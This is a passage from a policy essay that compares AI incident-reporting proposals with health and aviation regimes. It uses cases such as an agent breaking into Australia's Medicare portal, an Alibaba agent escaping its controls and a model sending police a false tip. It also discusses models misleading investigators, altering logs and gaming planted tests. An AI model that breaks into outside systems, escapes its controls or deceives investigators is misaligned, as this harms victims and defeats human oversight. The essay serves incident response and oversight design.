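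Staged deadlines make a broad test less burdensome, because the first notice takes little work. The proposals differ on how soon that notice should be due. Ortega allows 24 hours at most. Arnold and Llerena think many events can be reported later, so that engineers can deal with the problem first, and suggest a bare notice where full reporting would interfere with that work. SAFE's draft has four stages: notify affected organisations as soon as possible, send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish preliminary facts within 30 days where appropriate, and describe the repairs within 90 days.

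The order in SAFE's draft is sensible, because an organisation can act on a two-line message saying that an agent has entered its system, while a regulator can usually wait a few days for a better report. Developers could send minor cases in monthly batches.

### Applying the test to the Medicare breach

The four questions in the health regulations need some changes for AI. The last one, about restrictions on trade and travel, has no close equivalent, and it is more useful to ask whether anyone outside the company needs to act:

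1. Did the event cause serious harm, or could it easily have done so?
2. Was the agent's behaviour unusual or unexpected?
3. Did the agent reach systems outside its operator's control, or is there a significant risk that it will?
4. Does anyone outside the company need to act, for example by closing a flaw or checking their own agents?

As in the health regulations, a developer that answers yes to two questions would have 48 hours to assess the event and 24 more to notify the affected organisation and a national contact point for AI.

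In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal. The answer to the first question is debatable, because OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records. The answer to the other three is yes: nobody had told the agent to break in, the portal belonged to a foreign government, and Services Australia had a flaw to fix. OpenAI would still have to report the incident if a lawyer disputed any one of those three answers.

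OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. If the clock started that day, the deadlines compare with events as follows:

| Step | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Notify Services Australia (48 + 24 hours) | 15 August | 10 September |
| First confidential report (SAFE's four business days) | 18 August | No such body existed |
| Publish preliminary facts (SAFE's 30 days) | 11 September | 23 September, by the Australian prime minister |

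If OpenAI had met the deadline, the test would have brought the notice to Australia forward by 26 days, from 83 days after the break-in to 57. But the agent had broken in on 19 June, and up to 54 days passed before any deadline started to run.

The test doesn't flag every incident. An agent that deletes some files in its own test environment, where engineers expect such mistakes, gets four noes. The false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police gets at least two yeses, although it did little harm. That seems right, because the police needed to know the tip was false, but it also means officials would receive many small cases.

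### Finding and checking events without relying on the developer

Reporting deadlines can't help with events that a developer overlooks or hides. In the bird flu outbreak, officials made progress once they could sample milk at processing plants instead of waiting for farmers to call. Similarly, Hugging Face noticed the July intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. In a similar case at Alibaba, described in a reader's comment on CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, a cloud firewall detected an escaping agent. The team training the agent blamed an ordinary intruder until they compared the firewall's timestamps with their own training records.

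AI has no equivalent of the milk tank, where one sample covers dozens of farms. Cloud companies come closest, because many agents run on their computers. Researchers could also set up decoys that no legitimate agent has a reason to touch.

An outsider who notices an agent still has to find out whose it is, which is why GovAI wants better attribution. Developers could, for example, attach a signed label to every request their agents send. Criminals would remove the labels, and an agent that escaped its controls might bypass the software that adds them, but labels would help in the many cases where an agent just goes beyond its intended task. Cloud customers could reasonably object to having their traffic read, so monitoring should start with connection records rather than content.

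Most of what such monitors flag will be harmless, so people have to check it in stages, as WHO does with news reports. The second check shouldn't use the same AI model as the first, because it would probably repeat many of the same mistakes.

Officials also need to be able to ask developers to verify a rumour by a deadline, much as WHO can ask governments. Officials should keep developers' logs confidential, because developers will object that the logs contain trade secrets and customers' data. Arnold and Llerena agree that disclosure laws need clear rules on confidentiality.

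Shared identifiers would let a victim, a developer and a regulator know that they are discussing the same event. CVE numbers do this for software flaws, but an AI regime should adapt the idea. A software flaw is the same in every copy of a program, and one fix removes it, whereas an agent's misbehaviour can depend on its instructions, its tools and chance, so engineers may not be able to reproduce it. An AI regime could give each incident one number and the weakness behind it another, if investigators find that weakness. CSET also wants a standard classification. Matias and Zhang warn that no standards yet exist for reporting AI incidents or analysing them afterwards, and without standards nobody could compare the reports that the numbers link.

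### Aviation's confidential reports

SAFE's developers modeled it on aviation. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early because of an ambiguous instruction and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same accident. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach pilots at other airlines.

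The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could punish them. NASA, the space agency, took over the reports in 1976. The system works like this:

1. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a report.
2. NASA's analysts may call for details, then remove anything that identifies the person.
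3. NASA publishes the lessons and warns the FAA or others about hazards.
4. If the FAA learns of the violation in another way, the pilot can show proof of having filed a report within ten days.
5. The FAA then imposes no fine or suspension, provided that the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and was the pilot's first in five years.

Gabriel Accascina, who wrote the CircleID article, once used the system. Another radio call had drowned out part of a controller's instruction to stay out of busy airspace, and he thought he had been cleared to enter it. Nothing happened, but the same confusion could have killed someone. He reported the incident because NASA protected his identity and had no power to punish him.

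SAFE would also keep reports confidential, and the Linux Foundation says its purpose is learning rather than blame. But governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers", and Accascina objects that no public institution has NASA's role. There is also no formal safe harbour. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been little resistance and that companies wanted to share. That may well be true of technical findings, but a report that exposes a company to a lawsuit is harder to share. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed, and when engineers knew, is just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher.

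SAFE's draft improves on current law in one respect, because under it "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". A developer would have to report an agent that broke into a real company even if the agent believed it was in a simulation.

A bigger difficulty is that outsiders can't see most AI events. Air traffic controllers can see on radar that a plane has entered the wrong airspace, so a pilot who stays silent may be caught anyway and has good reason to report in exchange for protection from punishment. An AI company that stays silent often won't be caught, so the same protection gives it less reason to report.

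Let q be the chance that outsiders discover a hidden event, P the company's loss if they do, and R the loss from reporting it, in lawsuits and reputation, even with full immunity from fines. A company that cares only about money will report when:

q × P > R

If the penalty for concealment (P) is $10 million and the cost of reporting (R) is $2 million, the company will report only if the chance of discovery is above 20 percent. If outsiders discover only 5 percent of incidents, P would have to exceed $40 million to make reporting worthwhile. A safe harbour therefore works best when regulators can also detect incidents independently and impose heavy penalties for concealment.

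A safe harbour can also shield a negligent company. Under a separate scheme for airlines, the FAA generally forgoes fines for violations that an airline reports before the FAA finds them and then corrects. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines used the scheme to report that it had missed mandatory checks for cracks on 46 aircraft. It kept flying them for several more days, with an FAA supervisor's knowledge. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine a year later, after two of its inspectors had taken the matter to Congress.

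Lawmakers could reduce this risk by protecting only prompt and complete reports of inadvertent failures, and only if the company stops the activity. Victims should keep their right to compensation, and a company that repeats the same failure should lose the protection. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also proposes penalties for deliberate or negligent misreporting, and approved auditors to help detect it. Even so, a pilot scheme, as GovAI suggests, is wiser than a promise of permanent protection, because nobody knows how AI companies would respond.

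Aviation's reporting system would probably work better for individual engineers than for companies, because an engineer's position is more like a pilot's. An engineer who saw an AI agent escape could report it to a neutral public body and keep some protection from their employer. But only a few companies build the most advanced models, so removing names from a report may not hide which company it concerns.

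### Alarms, experts and authority

The emergency committee that split over COVID-19 in January 2020 could only advise for or against declaring an emergency. An AI regime should have several levels of alarm from the start and attach a specific action to each. The lowest could require developers to check their own agents for the same behaviour, the next could suspend a model's internet access, and the highest could withdraw the model. Critics of graded health alarms fear that officials would use the middle levels to put off hard decisions. Fixed actions reduce that danger, because even a middle level then has consequences. The levels should reflect how much harm was possible as well as how much occurred, or every near miss would get the lowest rating. A public agency should make the final rating, since developers have an interest in a low one.

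A surge team is harder to copy. GOARN can borrow a virologist from Melbourne because Melbourne's laboratory doesn't compete with Fiji's. Many people who understand frontier models work for competing companies, and no company wants a rival's engineer reading its logs. If several developers shared the same weakness, they would also all need their experts at once, as GOARN's members do in a pandemic. Governments should therefore employ a permanent core of specialists and borrow others from universities and security companies. This is expensive, and Gailmard and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of only $10 million in 2024.

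Someone must also be responsible for cases that fall between agencies. A company whose agent breaks into a foreign hospital might now need to contact the hospital, a cyber agency, a privacy regulator and an AI office. Each country could name one contact point that is reachable at any hour and can pass a report to the right agencies, and each large developer could do the same. If Australia had had such a contact point, OpenAI's message might not have sat in a public inbox for a day and a half.

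American states may resist giving up control. Arnold and Llerena think the federal government should lead on national security, and find it confusing that some state laws restrict sharing what developers disclose about internal use of their models. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would combine incident reporting, independent audits and an emergency power with limits on state law, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) prefers a voluntary national hub, probably at NIST. Companies might trust NIST more than a regulator, but a voluntary hub depends on the companies with the most to hide choosing to report.

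Funding for these bodies should not depend on yearly renewal, as the CVE contract did. One option is a legally required fee on large developers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates. But if only a few companies paid, each would have considerable influence, so Congress should set the fee. It should also keep a reserve in case one of the companies fails.

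Independent investigation has the widest support. GovAI and CSET both ask for it. LaRoche notes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (2026) that state laws require reports but don't specify what investigation should follow or what evidence companies must keep. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) asks developers to collect and retain evidence, but compliance is voluntary. The fate of America's Cyber Safety Review Board suggests that investigators need a law that lets them demand evidence and protects them from sudden dismissal.

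The proposals conflict over what should happen after an incident. Ortega would let one agency investigate it and order changes across the industry. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and recommends changes, while the Federal Aviation Administration makes the rules. Dividing the work this way is slower, but it is worth copying because it lets investigators criticise the regulator's rules.

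Thallam (2026) argues in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that the recent failures came from faulty test environments and that security standards several years old could have prevented them. If so, the immediate remedy is to follow those standards, which is routine and inexpensive. Investigators would still be useful because they could find out which standards each company had ignored.

### Where the comparison breaks down

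An AI company may hold the only full record of what its agent did, and investigators would blame that same company. Victims have part of the evidence, as Hugging Face did, but they can't see the agent's instructions or its earlier attempts. A virus has no control over a hospital's records, but an agent with enough access might alter the logs itself. Developers should therefore copy each log entry, as it is made, to a system that neither the agent nor the team running it can change. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compares the software around an agent, which can record everything it does, to an aircraft's flight recorder, but the comparison holds only if the records survive and someone independent can read them.

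Unlike pathogens, AI models may also try to look harmless when examined. Matias and Zhang warn that training by trial and reward gives models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to minimise the problem. Planted test cases help measure how many threats a human team misses, but they could give misleading results if a model recognises them and behaves well only then. Investigators should trust records of what an agent did more than the agent's explanation.

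Speed is another difference. In theory, a worm that doubled the number of machines it controlled every hour would go from one machine to almost 17 million in a day, before a 24-hour notice was due. Real networks would slow it down, but an emergency committee would still act far too late. Eddy (2026) reports in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* that the American cyber agency issued guidance on this problem in December. Operators need software that cuts off an agent automatically and a rule agreed in advance on who may restore its access. Incident reports would then mainly help protect later targets.

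Health and security networks improved mostly in response to their failures, and after each one people were still there to build something better. Ortega notes that experts fear AI could contribute to engineered pandemics or attacks on power grids that kill thousands of people or more. If the first such event were bad enough, there might be no later chance to apply its lessons. The likelihood of this is disputed, but even a small chance makes near misses much more valuable, since they may be the only failures people can safely learn from. That chance also weakens the case for requiring reports only of severe harm.

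### Where AI is easier to watch than disease

WHO must work with the 196 parties to its regulations and, through them, a vast number of clinics. Only a few companies develop the most capable AI models, so officials can know the people responsible at each company, inspect its monitoring and rehearse a response with all the companies in one room.

The logs are an even greater advantage. A developer can write a new detection rule and run it on months of old records, whereas a doctor who learns of a new disease can't go back and examine every past patient. OpenAI found the Medicare breach this way. After the Hugging Face breach became public, developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had noticed or disclosed, according to Matias and Zhang. A regime could make this routine by requiring every large developer to search its logs whenever one of them reports a new kind of failure. That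 would take little work compared with tracing the contacts of Ebola patients, but it works only if developers keep the logs long enough.

A developer can also withdraw a model from all its customers at once, whereas a software maker has to wait for users to install a fix and nobody can recall a virus. Withdrawal would disrupt hospitals and businesses that depend on the model, so they need a fallback, and the developer would lose revenue until it restored access. A developer cannot withdraw a model once someone has published or stolen its weights.
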